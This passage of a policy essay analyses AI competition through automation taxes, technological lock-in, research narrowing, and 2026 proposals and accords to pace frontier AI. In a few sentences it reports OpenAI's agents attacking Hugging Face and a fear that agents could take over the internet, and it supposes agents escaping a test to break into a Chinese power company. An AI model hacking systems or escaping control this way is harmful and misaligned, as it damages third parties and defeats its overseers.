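Foreign rivalry is more likely to matter by discouraging governments from taxing automation. In the example with ten companies, the tax that would cut automation to the most profitable level is 31.5 per task. It would raise the cost of AI from 30 to 61.5 for American companies, while competitors in a country without the tax would still pay 30. A government could charge the same tax on imports, but that would be difficult for services such as software. *Should Robots be Taxed?* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2022) offers a milder version, a tax that ends once the routine workers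 who are too old to change occupation have retired. Even a temporary tax would put domestic companies at a disadvantage while it lasted.

Industry has already used this argument in Europe. In 2017 the European Parliament considered taxing robot owners to fund support and retraining for displaced workers. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry group, said such a tax would harm competitiveness and employment. Parliament rejected the tax before China published its national AI plan and more than five years before ChatGPT was released.

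## How early choices become hard to reverse

A lower standard does less damage if a government or company can raise it again. Critics of AI competition fear lock-in, in which a technology or rule stays in place because switching has become too difficult, even if a better one exists. Economists disagree about how often this happens. In AI, the clearest case is the release of an open-weight model, because nobody can recall the copies people have downloaded. Most other early choices look hard to reverse but not permanent.

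### How a worse technology can win

Many technologies improve as more people adopt them, because makers learn from experience and users share skills and accessories. Economists call this increasing returns. Arthur (1989) showed in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* that increasing returns can leave an economy with an inferior technology that is hard to replace using ordinary taxes and subsidies.

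Suppose companies choose one at a time between two AI systems. System A gives each adopter a benefit of 10, plus 1 for every earlier adopter of A. System B is safer and gives a benefit of 8, plus 2 for every earlier adopter of B. The first company chooses A, because 10 is more than 8. The second would get 11 from A but still only 8 from B, which has no adopters yet, so it chooses A too. Each later company has a stronger reason to do the same.

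| Earlier adopters, all of A | A pays the next company | B pays the next company | B would pay if they had all chosen B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| **2** | 12 | 8 | 12 |
| **5** | 15 | 8 | 18 |
| **10** | 20 | 8 | 28 |

The first ten companies get 145 in total from A and would have got 170 from B. Each took the better offer available at the time, so no company made a mistake.

At the start, a government that preferred B could have changed the outcome by paying the first company slightly more than 2 and the second a token amount. After ten companies have adopted A, a subsidy of 5 would have no effect. The government would have to pay the next company 12, the one after that 10, and so on until six companies had adopted B, about 42 in total. If 20 companies had already adopted A, the total would be about 132.

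In this example, everyone has the same preferences and the result is predictable. In an earlier version of the work, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur (1983) also considers adopters with different tastes who arrive in random order. Suppose half of them value A by 3 more than B, the other half value B by 3 more than A, and each earlier adopter adds 1 to a system's value. Once either system is more than three adopters ahead, even people who would otherwise prefer its rival choose the leader. Chance eventually produces such a lead, which then grows with each new adopter.

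Both technologies can survive if the benefits of extra adopters level off. Arthur also warns that a government may not know which technology deserves support, and that exploring many technologies is expensive.

### How light water won the reactor market

The history of nuclear power is a useful comparison because foreign rivalry influenced the early choices. Most nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, in which ordinary water cools the fuel. Other designs use gas or heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen. In the first years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate, according to the trade journal Nuclear Engineering International.

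Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, traces the success of light water largely to the US Navy. The Navy wanted a compact reactor for submarines and invested heavily in light water under Captain Hyman Rickover. Its first nuclear submarine, the *Nautilus*, sailed under nuclear power in January 1955.

The Cold War also put pressure on the civilian programme. The Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear bomb in August 1953, and American officials wanted to show quickly that the United States led in peaceful uses of the atom. That December, President Eisenhower offered other countries help with nuclear power in his "Atoms for Peace" speech. Drexel (2026) of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, writes in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* that the speech forced the Soviet Union to compete in building reactors abroad.

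Light water was the quickest option because American engineers already had experience with it. The government put Rickover in charge of its first full-scale civilian plant, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, and Rickover's team adapted a design meant for an aircraft carrier. The plant began supplying electricity in December 1957. In the 1960s General Electric and Westinghouse, which had both worked on naval reactors, sold light-water plants at fixed prices and lost money on them to win customers. By the time other designs were ready for the market, light water was entrenched. France abandoned its own gas-cooled design in 1969.

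The Navy had good reasons to use light-water reactors in submarines, where space is scarce. The problem was using the same design on land, where a compact reactor matters much less. An AI system that an army or intelligence agency chose in a hurry could spread to civilian use in the same way.

It is less certain that the world ended up with the wrong reactor. Cowan notes that light water is considered inferior to other technologies, but those technologies never received the same investment, so nobody knows how well they would have worked with it.

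### Why some economists doubt lock-in

The economists Liebowitz and Margolis argue in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* that people often confuse three situations. In the first, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. In the second, people later regret the choice but could not have known better. In the third, someone knew of a better option that was feasible even after counting the cost of switching, but the market did not adopt it. Liebowitz and Margolis consider the third situation rare.

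They give two reasons why a market would avoid it. First, buyers can look ahead. If the companies in the example knew that many others would follow, and that their payoff would keep rising as more joined, they could all choose B from the start. Second, a technology's owner can subsidise its first users and recover the money later. Because B is worth 170 to ten companies and A only 145, B's owner can afford bigger discounts than A's.

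Their main historical case is the home video recorder. Sony launched Betamax in April 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. Its rival VHS arrived in 1977 with a larger cassette that could record for longer, and was outselling Betamax within months. By mid-1979 VHS was ahead by more than two to one. Betamax's early lead did not protect it from a product that buyers preferred.

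Liebowitz and Margolis also dispute the best-known example of lock-in, the QWERTY keyboard. Christopher Sholes designed it in 1873 to stop typewriter keys from jamming, and Arthur mentions a report that a later layout was 35% faster. Liebowitz and Margolis say the keyboard's history does not show a harmful lock-in. In *The Troubled Path of the Lock-In Movement* (2013), they recall that, despite their challenges to the evidence, lock-in theories soon featured in antitrust cases, most famously against Microsoft.

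Railway builders lacked perfect foresight but understood that early adoption mattered, according to a review drawing on Douglas Puffert's history of track gauges and quoted in *Lock-In, Path Dependence, and Efficiency* (Klein, 2010). Some deliberately tried to lock in the gauge they preferred. The White House similarly wants the world to build on American AI.

The critics' argument is strongest when the people who choose a technology also bear the consequences. B's owner can recover an early discount from customers who value B, but not from strangers whom B protects from an accident or a cyberattack. If most of the benefit of a safer AI system goes to strangers, neither buyers' foresight nor the owner's discounts will make companies choose it. That would be a reason to regulate even without increasing returns, although increasing returns would make delay more harmful.

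### What it would cost to change course in AI

AI depends on several kinds of early choice, and some would be much harder to reverse than others. There are few measurements of the costs, so these ratings are rough:

| Early choice | Main obstacle to reversing it | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Chips** | Data centres and factories built for current models | Very high at once, moderate over several years |
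| **Software** | Code written for one supplier's chips | Moderate and probably falling |
| **Trained staff** | Years of experience with one method | Moderate, but slow |
| **Published weights** | Copies outside the developer's control | Recall is practically impossible |
| **Technical standards** | Users must switch together | Low if software can translate between standards, otherwise high |
| **Laws** | Companies and officials who have adapted to them | Low on paper, often high in politics |

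Chips helped decide which kind of AI succeeded. Nearly all leading systems use deep learning, in which large networks of artificial neurons learn patterns from data. Its key ideas date from the 1950s and 1980s but became practical on a large scale only in the 2010s, partly because graphics chips designed for video games happened to suit them. The researcher Sara Hooker calls such luck a "hardware lottery". Deep learning's success then attracted money for more data and better chips, which made it harder to challenge.

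A developer that wanted to use a very different method today might find no suitable chips. But AI chips wear out or become obsolete within several years, so buyers can regularly choose again. Google already trains its models on chips it designed.

Much AI software runs on CUDA, a programming platform that Nvidia introduced in 2007 for its own chips. Switching to another chip supplier means rewriting and retesting code. Large companies can afford this, and AI coding agents are making it cheaper. Staff skills take longer to change. An engineer might learn a new method in a year or two, but a university that has stopped teaching a subject also needs to find new teachers before it can offer the subject again.

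Developers cannot take back a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, once they have published them. When American export controls restricted two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, the company could switch them off for everyone. Moonshot could not do that with Kimi K3.1 Pro, because people can keep running their own copies. A developer that publishes weights therefore has to take precautions before release, as Moonshot did during training. A published model's hacking skills become less useful as defenders fix the weaknesses they exploit, but any instructions it gives for making a weapon may stay dangerous for decades.

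Technical standards can be hard to replace because each user wants to match the others. In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect AI models to other software, and OpenAI and Google adopted it within months. If it turned out to have a serious security flaw, thousands of products might need changes. Even so, software standards are easier to replace than a railway's track gauge, because programmers can often write a converter between two standards instead of rebuilding everything that uses the old one.

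Laws can become outdated because legislators write them around existing products. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act had no specific rules for general-purpose models, so legislators added them during negotiations. The final Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. A dangerous model could fall below that threshold, although the Commission can adjust it without a new law.

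Weakening a law can be quicker than creating one. The AI Act took more than three years to pass, while the amendment that postponed its duties for high-risk systems took about eight months. But companies that have already paid to comply with a strict rule may defend it because it burdens new competitors, so lock-in can protect high standards as well as low ones.

### Whether competition produces narrow AI

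The leading AI products are general-purpose models, and the same models are used to write software, answer medical questions and analyse intelligence. They do not match the expectation of some critics that competition will lock in AI useful mainly for surveillance, advertising or war. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe advanced AI in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* as a general-purpose technology with potentially broad benefits, although they are sceptical of many of the industry's predictions.

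A company that sells one model to hospitals, programmers and armies has a commercial reason to make it broadly useful, although specialised surveillance systems still exist. A wide range of uses can also make it harder to notice how few designs there are. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) calls for developers to resist converging on the chatbot and for more work on systems that people do not operate through conversation.

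Kapoor and colleagues identify another kind of narrowness, a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked results and its performance on open-ended ones. A computer can test whether a program runs, but judging whether a research question is worth asking takes expertise. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers frontier agents wrote. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests as models improve.

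Competition could widen this gap, because companies advertise their benchmark scores, and benchmarks need answers that someone can mark. But even a developer with no rivals would find it easier to train a model on tasks that a computer can check. The gap is therefore weak evidence that competition has an effect, and it may not last.

### Whether AI research has narrowed

A narrowing of research would matter more for lock-in, because methods neglected now might later become alternatives. In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020) looked for such a narrowing in a repository of 1.84 million scientific preprints. They identified the papers on AI and used a program to sort the words in their summaries into topics. After removing uninformative topics, they had 557.

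They then measured diversity in three ways: how evenly papers were spread over topics, how different the topics were from one another, and a combination of both. One measure of evenness was the concentration index that economists use for markets. If ten topics each have 10% of the papers, the index is 1,000. If one topic has 55% and the other nine have 5% each, the index is 3,250, even though there are still ten topics.

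The diversity of AI research had stagnated in recent years, even though the field was growing so fast that about 60% of the AI papers dated from after 2018. Research involving companies was less diverse than academic research and more influential. Company researchers concentrated on deep learning that needs a lot of data and computing power, and worked less on other methods, on ethics and on uses such as health care. But companies do not publish everything, and Klinger and colleagues think the companies' unpublished work is probably more applied.

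Newer measures mostly point towards concentration:

- *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) divides AI research into 150 topics. Inequality between their shares of research fell until about 2012 and then rose.
- *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) finds that the ranking of topics changed abruptly after 2022 at all five publication venues it covers. At one venue for language research, large language models went from almost no papers to about 445 in 2025, while work on older topics stagnated.
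- *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) finds that computer science papers have become more alike as the field gathers around deep learning and generative AI. Much of the similarity between papers comes from their format, though.

These measures can exaggerate the loss of variety. A researcher who once built a specialized translation program may now use a language model instead, and a topic count could record that as a move from translation to language models. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) also finds that between 2020 and 2025 research shifted towards safety, AI agents, and systems that combine text with images and other data. The field seems to be applying fewer basic methods to more problems.

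Klinger and colleagues suggest that publication, commercial and geopolitical races encourage researchers to favour quick returns, but their study describes trends and does not test these causes. Geopolitical rivalry is unlikely to be the main cause of the growing inequality between research topics, which began around 2012, when deep learning started to produce striking results, five years before China's national AI plan.

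AI research has also moved away from a dominant method before. From the 1950s to the 1980s, many researchers tried to build intelligence from explicit rules and symbols, while the basic ideas of deep learning needed better computers to become practical. A neglected method can evidently return after decades, as long as someone keeps working on it.

### Whether three rivals keep alternatives alive

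Rival powers might preserve variety by refusing to depend on one another. American limits on chip exports, for example, have given China a reason to develop its own chips and software. Drexel thinks neither country is likely to gain a large enough lead to impose its values on the world for long.

However, separate markets do not guarantee different choices. If the United States, China and the EU each had their own market for systems A and B, with the same payoffs as before, the first company in each would choose A, and all three industries would have the same flaw.

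The result changes if one power starts with different preferences. Suppose EU law raises the value of B to European companies by 3. In a separate market, the first European company gets 11 from B and 10 from A, so it chooses B and others follow. If European companies shared a market with American companies that had already adopted A twice, A would be worth 12 to them and B only 11, so they would choose A. In this case, separate markets keep the safer system, B, in use, and companies elsewhere could later see how well it worked.

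Countries' choices of nuclear reactor did not always follow their political alliances. The Soviet Union, America's main rival, also built many light-water reactors, while Britain and Canada, both American allies, kept gas-cooled and heavy-water reactors in use for decades. The variety that rivalry produces is not always safer, since the best-known Soviet alternative to the light-water reactor was the graphite design that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986.

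The United States and China differ more in how they distribute AI models than in how they build them. Both rely on large language models, and new techniques spread quickly between them. This exchange prevents either country from locking in a lead, but it strengthens the method they share. If that method produces models that nobody can fully explain, a buyer who switches from an American supplier to a Chinese one gains little explainability.

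The political values built into a technology may be easier to change than technical methods. Drexel worries that cheap Chinese models and surveillance systems will spread the Communist Party's values abroad. But the same essay describes how American engineers built the internet to resist central control and how China turned it into a tool of censorship. The original design did not settle how a determined government would use the internet, though changing it took China a huge and lasting effort.

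The EU has the clearest reason to want AI that differs from the models American and Chinese companies make, because its law requires explanations and human oversight. It could support developers of more explainable systems, much as Canada supported its own nuclear reactor. But its programme for very large computing centres is better suited to building more models like the American and Chinese ones.

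## Agreements that could set a minimum standard

A government or company that would not accept a burdensome limit alone may accept one that also binds its rivals. In 2026 the heads of leading American AI companies called for slower development, six companies signed a safety accord at the White House, and the United States and China set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. So far none of these steps limits how fast anyone develops AI, and none has a known penalty for noncompliance. They also deal almost entirely with catastrophic risks and leave out user rights and work.

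### What makes a promise hold

Governments A and B would both be better off if both kept their safety rules, but each is tempted to weaken its own. An agreement can overcome this temptation if it defines a limit, lets each government see whether the other respects it, and ensures that a government that breaks it loses more than it gains.

A promise to develop AI responsibly fails the first of these requirements, because nobody can say when someone has broken it. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal for AI developers, relies on test results instead. A developer whose model fails tests for dangerous abilities pauses certain work. The other developers learn of the failure and pause related work too, and all of them take precautions before resuming.

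How long a breach stays hidden matters as much as the limit itself. Suppose A and B receive the payoffs from the original prisoner's dilemma every month, and each values a payoff 10% less for every month it has to wait. If both keep the rule, each gets 3 a month, worth 30 in total. If A secretly lowers its rule, it gets 4 a month until B finds out and lowers its own. After that, both get 2 a month.

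| Months before B finds out | Value to A of breaking the rule | Value to A of keeping it |
|---|---|---|
| **3** | 25.4 | 30 |
| **6** | 29.4 | 30 |
| **9** | 32.3 | 30 |

Government A gains from a breach only if it stays hidden for at least seven months. If a payoff loses 20% of its value with each month of waiting, perhaps because both governments think the race is nearly over, hiding the breach for four months is enough. A penalty, such as losing access to chips or to a large market, would let the agreement hold even if breaches took longer to detect.

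### Hidden models and the temptation to cheat

Pacing means deliberately limiting the speed of frontier AI development without stopping it. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) examine when two companies would do this without a government forcing them. They think their results might also apply to the United States and China. Each company in the model can race, slow down or pause, and can switch at any time, whereas in their earlier model, *Racing to Ruin*, a company that stopped could not restart. Knowledge about safety advances at a steady rate. Whenever the more advanced company's AI gets ahead of that knowledge, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits.

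In the simplest case, where the risk stays the same however far ahead the AI is, both companies do better by keeping pace with safety than by racing when

yearly risk of disaster from racing > yearly profit growth from racing − yearly profit growth from pacing

If profits would grow by 20% a year in a race and 10% a year with pacing, both companies gain from pacing once the risk is above about 10% a year.

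Whether pacing lasts also depends on how each company expects the other to behave. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing is the stable outcome when the risk is low, and pacing when it is high. At intermediate risk, either can be stable. An agreement would probably help most in this middle range, because each company is willing to hold back as long as it expects the other to.

AI companies often have stronger models internally than the ones they have released. Fudenberg and Koh therefore include in their analysis a delay before a company can see its rival's progress. A longer delay makes cheating more attractive, because a company that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. An agreement that covered only released models would leave companies free to cheat on unreleased ones, where rivals are least likely to notice.

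In *Racing to Ruin*, faster detection could backfire because each company waited for the other to stop first. That problem is probably smaller when a company can restart, since pausing first no longer means stopping permanently. The newer model still simplifies a great deal, with only two companies and safety research that advances at the same speed whatever they do.

### The calls for slower development in 2026

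In June Anthropic proposed a synchronised pause in frontier development. According to a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, the company saw AI that develops its own successors as a turning point, because people would then be less involved in training and progress could outpace governments' ability to respond. The proposal was received less warmly than Anthropic had hoped, according to the commentary.

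In July more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. By late September it had more than 1,300 signatures. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, reports that critics called the signatories naive about China and accused them of seeking rules that would favour their own companies. Critics also asked why the industry wanted Washington to stop work that the companies could stop themselves. Part of the answer is that the companies face a prisoner's dilemma, because one that stops alone does not stop its competitors.

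On 12 September, Amodei (2026) published his own plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, giving two reasons for his change of mind. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. OpenAI's agents had also attacked Hugging Face, and Amodei feared that a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet within six to 12 months. He thinks a pause would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He argues that even an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

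Elon Musk, who runs xAI, replied that "Dario is right", and OpenAI's Sam Altman told employees that the company was considering slowing down (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). OpenAI had delayed the launch of its Astra model the week before to strengthen its safeguards. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported pacing development. Altman wrote that American competitive pressure could not justify recklessness (Huamani and Chan, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*).

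These statements are evidence that the companies would prefer a slower race, a preference that the definition of a race to the bottom requires. But the statements were easy to make, and each executive could expect not to have to act unless the others did.

### From narrow bans to a full pause

Amodei's plan has three steps, which need not happen in order. In the first, AI companies would give outside evaluators permanent access to their offices and systems, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. In the second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, with government support. In the third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

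Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and has since begun working with such evaluators. Altman said OpenAI would do the same. This step matters for the other steps because an evaluator with an employee's access can see models the company has not released.

For the international step, Amodei describes four levels of agreement, from the most feasible to the hardest. What inspectors would need to see follows from what each level would restrict:

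| Level | What governments would agree | What inspectors would need to see |
|---|---|---|
| **Ban on narrow, dangerous uses** | Nobody uses AI to make biological weapons or lets users do so | How models respond to dangerous requests |
| **Testing before release** | Tests for cyber and biological risks, perhaps through a global standards body | Finished models that are not yet public |
| **Speed limit** | A limit on AI that develops better versions of itself | How companies use their internal models in research |
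| **Full pacing or a pause** | A large cut in the overall rate of AI development | All large development projects, including secret ones |

The levels get harder to verify as they get more ambitious. Even the first, a ban on narrow uses, is not easy to verify, because outsiders can test a public model but not a secret weapons laboratory. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no system of inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after joining it. This ban on narrow uses of AI still has an advantage over the other levels, because a country gives up little by preventing strangers from making weapons with its AI.

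Amodei argues that a speed limit would also make AI much safer while doing little harm to each country's strategic position. He compares it to Cold War treaties that limited the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other. A speed limit on AI would be harder to verify, however. Satellites could count missile silos and can find large data centres, but they cannot show whether the chips inside are serving customers or training a more capable model.

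A second essay by Amodei, published on 30 November, proposes requirements in American law for risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and broader pacing. Such a law could bind competitors that have not signed an agreement, but only those within its jurisdiction.

### Objections to pacing

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects that a few powerful companies from one country would set the standards and the pace of development for everyone. He particularly opposes Amodei's idea of exempting these companies from antitrust law, which normally prevents competitors from agreeing to hold back their products. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts Amodei's warning about a commercial race to the bottom but points out that Anthropic is winning that race. If all the leaders slowed down equally, Anthropic would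 stay in front.

Cohere, as a smaller competitor, also has an interest here. But the concern is reasonable, and laws passed in public would address it better than an agreement between companies. Altman has said that OpenAI needs neither new legislation nor an antitrust exemption to start addressing safety. That may be true of evaluators and audits, but a joint limit on speed is much closer to what antitrust law forbids.

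Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, warns that companies will keep control of outside audits until they settle and publish their commitments. The federal government, too, has not published the framework behind the voluntary model reviews that Trump ordered in June. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked him on 9 September to release it. If the framework stays secret, neither the public nor a foreign government can tell whether a model has met it.

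Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute considers a coordinated slowdown possible in theory but "highly unrealistic" given the state of the world. She suggests that governments instead hold AI companies responsible for the risks they create, or limit the electricity and water available to data centres. A single country could do either without a treaty. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, is more optimistic about domestic action. Its *How to pace the US frontier* argues that the US government could already make American companies slow down with little preparation, starting with a temporary pause that would also cover internal models.

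Getting China to join is harder. The economist Christian Catalini argues that it would have reason to wait, because if American companies slowed down first, Chinese companies would catch up without giving anything in return, and China could negotiate later from a stronger position. The extra year or two that Amodei wants is also longer than the American lead, which Epoch AI has put at about seven months on average. Amodei believes that coordinated pacing would preserve the lead, and wants to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips. Those restrictions may slow China down, but they also give it a reason to distrust an American offer.

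In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project draws the opposite conclusion from the short lead. Lifland thinks making AI very safe will take many years of slower development, so an agreement with China is probably unavoidable. In Lifland's view, the United States should pause as soon as possible to show it is serious, and then negotiate. If China still insisted on racing, American companies would resume development as slowly as they could without falling behind.

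Pausing first is risky if Catalini is right, but how risky depends on how long the pause lasts. A two-month pause would use up less than a third of a seven-month lead. It would also give each side some evidence of how the other responds, which formal models can't provide.

Some critics think the companies are offering far too little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He says Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for AI research amounts to slowing to 85 km/h. The wait is short, although Anthropic calls it an experiment.

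Trump also pushed back against the September calls, and the White House does not want to lose the US lead over China. Amodei replies that a modest slowdown would give up little of that lead. By the end of the month, the administration had moved toward those calls on safety controls but not on speed.

### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Trump signed it together with leaders of the chipmaker Nvidia and five AI developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a two-page text that calls for four layers of protection:

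- Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and ensure that it does not hack other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator also tests the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board oversees all this work and receives the auditors' reports.

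The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. The accord says that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense, but for now it creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that he also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) describes the companies' side of the bargain as pressing ahead, sounding optimistic and policing themselves.

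The accord is fairly specific about which controls companies should have but weaker on exposing breaches. Auditors report to the company's own board, so rivals and the public might never hear of a failure. The accord also sets no penalties. All six companies are American, so it could reduce the pressure on them to compete with each other at the expense of safety, but it does nothing to reassure them about China.

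The accord does not cover how much of their computing power companies use to make AI more capable. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models that choice for three companies. In the main scenario, each uses half, and it takes them 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If a rule set the same share for all three, at the level that was best for them jointly, it would take 69 months.

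| Scenario | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| **Three companies race, with 5% of computing power spent on safety research** | 75% |
| **They race, but all must spend 25% on safety research** | 53.6% |
| **A common rule limits research on making AI more capable** | 4.1% |

In this model, most of the danger remains even with five times as much computing power for safety research. Gan concludes that the accord's audits could lower the risk but would not slow the race, because each company would still gain as much from speeding up.

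The companies race because they want a commercial prize and because each considers only a third of the danger its own speed creates. At racing speed, another month of delay would reduce the accumulated hazard by about 0.083, on a scale where 1.39 corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe. Without the prize, a company would accept the delay if it reduced the hazard by more than 0.0075. The prize therefore explains most of the difference. If only one company adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow only partway to it. A step such as Anthropic's six-week delay would then influence competitors somewhat, but much less than a common rule would.

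Gan also finds that if all companies published their discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, so they would slow to the pace they prefer as a group. In practice, companies publish late and selectively, and publishing immediately would also let foreign competitors learn from their discoveries.

These numbers illustrate a scenario rather than predict what will happen. The starting figures of 18 months and 75% are judgements by the AI Futures Project, and Gan set the strength of the prize so that the companies would race at the assumed speed. The model therefore cannot show that real companies race for the prize. If the initial risk is 25% instead of 75%, the prize accounts for less of the danger. The point about the accord does not depend on the exact numbers, because auditing safety controls does not reduce the reward for finishing first.

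### What governments have agreed

The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration, which focused on safety, at the first global AI safety summit in 2023. The declaration from the New Delhi summit in February 2026 instead emphasised voluntary, industry-led measures, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes how the American delegation there presented its "rejection of global governance" as a way to give countries control over their own AI. In July, when the United Nations held its first dialogue on AI governance, the Secretary-General called for the kind of global system the United States had rejected.

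The Trump administration has been more willing to deal with China directly. In September, around the time of a Chinese state visit, the White House announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The hotline could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. For example, if an American company's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company's systems, a quick explanation might persuade Beijing that it was not under attack. But the hotline does not limit AI development, and it relies on the country responsible for an incident to report it.

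Reports from Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen in November described "minimum guardrails" for AI. The two leaders reportedly agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions, but did not explain how either side would verify this. The same day, Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). The two positions are compatible if the administration accepts specific bargains with Beijing but rejects international bodies with power over American companies. In that case, it would accept a hotline but probably not the global standards body in Amodei's second level.

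On 30 November, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a broader agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Britain will pursue it during its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States, China and the EU. Their membership makes the G20 a suitable place to negotiate, but it works by consensus, so any one of them could block a strong text. Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham had also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, which means that waiting for rivals to agree can delay regulation at home.

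| | What it limits | How a breach could come to light | Known penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **White House Accord** | Weak safety controls, but not speed | Auditors and the company's board | None |
| **US-China hotline** | Nothing | Reports from the country responsible | None |
| **Shenzhen understanding** | Military decisions without human involvement, in undefined terms | No inspections announced | None |
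| **Manchester Compact (proposed)** | AI without human oversight | Disclosure and independent checks | Not yet specified |

### What the EU can contribute

No EU company has signed the accord, and the EU is not a party to the hotline. Its main contribution is the AI Act, whose enforceable duties for general-purpose models already supply most of what these agreements lack. The Act also binds American and Chinese companies that want European customers, so it can serve as a minimum standard without either government signing an agreement.

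The Act is weakest where Fudenberg and Koh find cheating most tempting. It generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so a company could build a much more capable model for internal use and face few duties in Europe until it released the model. The Act also does not limit the speed of development.

Amodei's second step, coordination among democracies, could give the EU a larger role. European regulators could help design common tests, and the EU could use access to its market to reward companies that accept embedded evaluators. But a speed limit would require cooperation from the United States, where most frontier companies are.

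### Agreements on rights and work

All four of Amodei's levels concern catastrophic risk or the speed of development, and the White House Accord does not mention the right to an explanation or the replacement of workers. One reason may be that a catastrophe could harm every country. China has little reason to bargain over an American lender's failure to explain why it refused a loan, because that harms only the lender's customer.

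The main international agreement on rights comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. Its convention on AI opened for signature in September 2024. The EU, Britain and the United States, then under President Biden, signed it, but China has not. Governments that ratify it must ensure that people can complain to an authority and get enough information to challenge important decisions made with AI. The convention exempts national security and gives governments considerable freedom in how they apply its principles to private companies.

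Agreements about work are less developed. In 2025 members of the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, decided to draft a binding convention on platform work, which would include rules on algorithms that manage workers. The convention was not designed to stop companies from replacing employees with AI.

Tax policy offers a more direct precedent for stopping countries from undercutting one another. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed that large multinational companies should pay at least 15% tax on their profits. If one country charges only 9%, others can collect the remaining 6%, so the low rate attracts few companies. The United States has since won an exemption from much of the scheme for American companies, which shows that a powerful country can weaken a minimum standard after others have adopted it.

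A similar minimum tax on automation would let a government discourage excessive replacement of workers without driving companies abroad. Governments would first have to agree on how to measure automation, which is harder than measuring profit because a company's accounts do not record which tasks its workers used to do.
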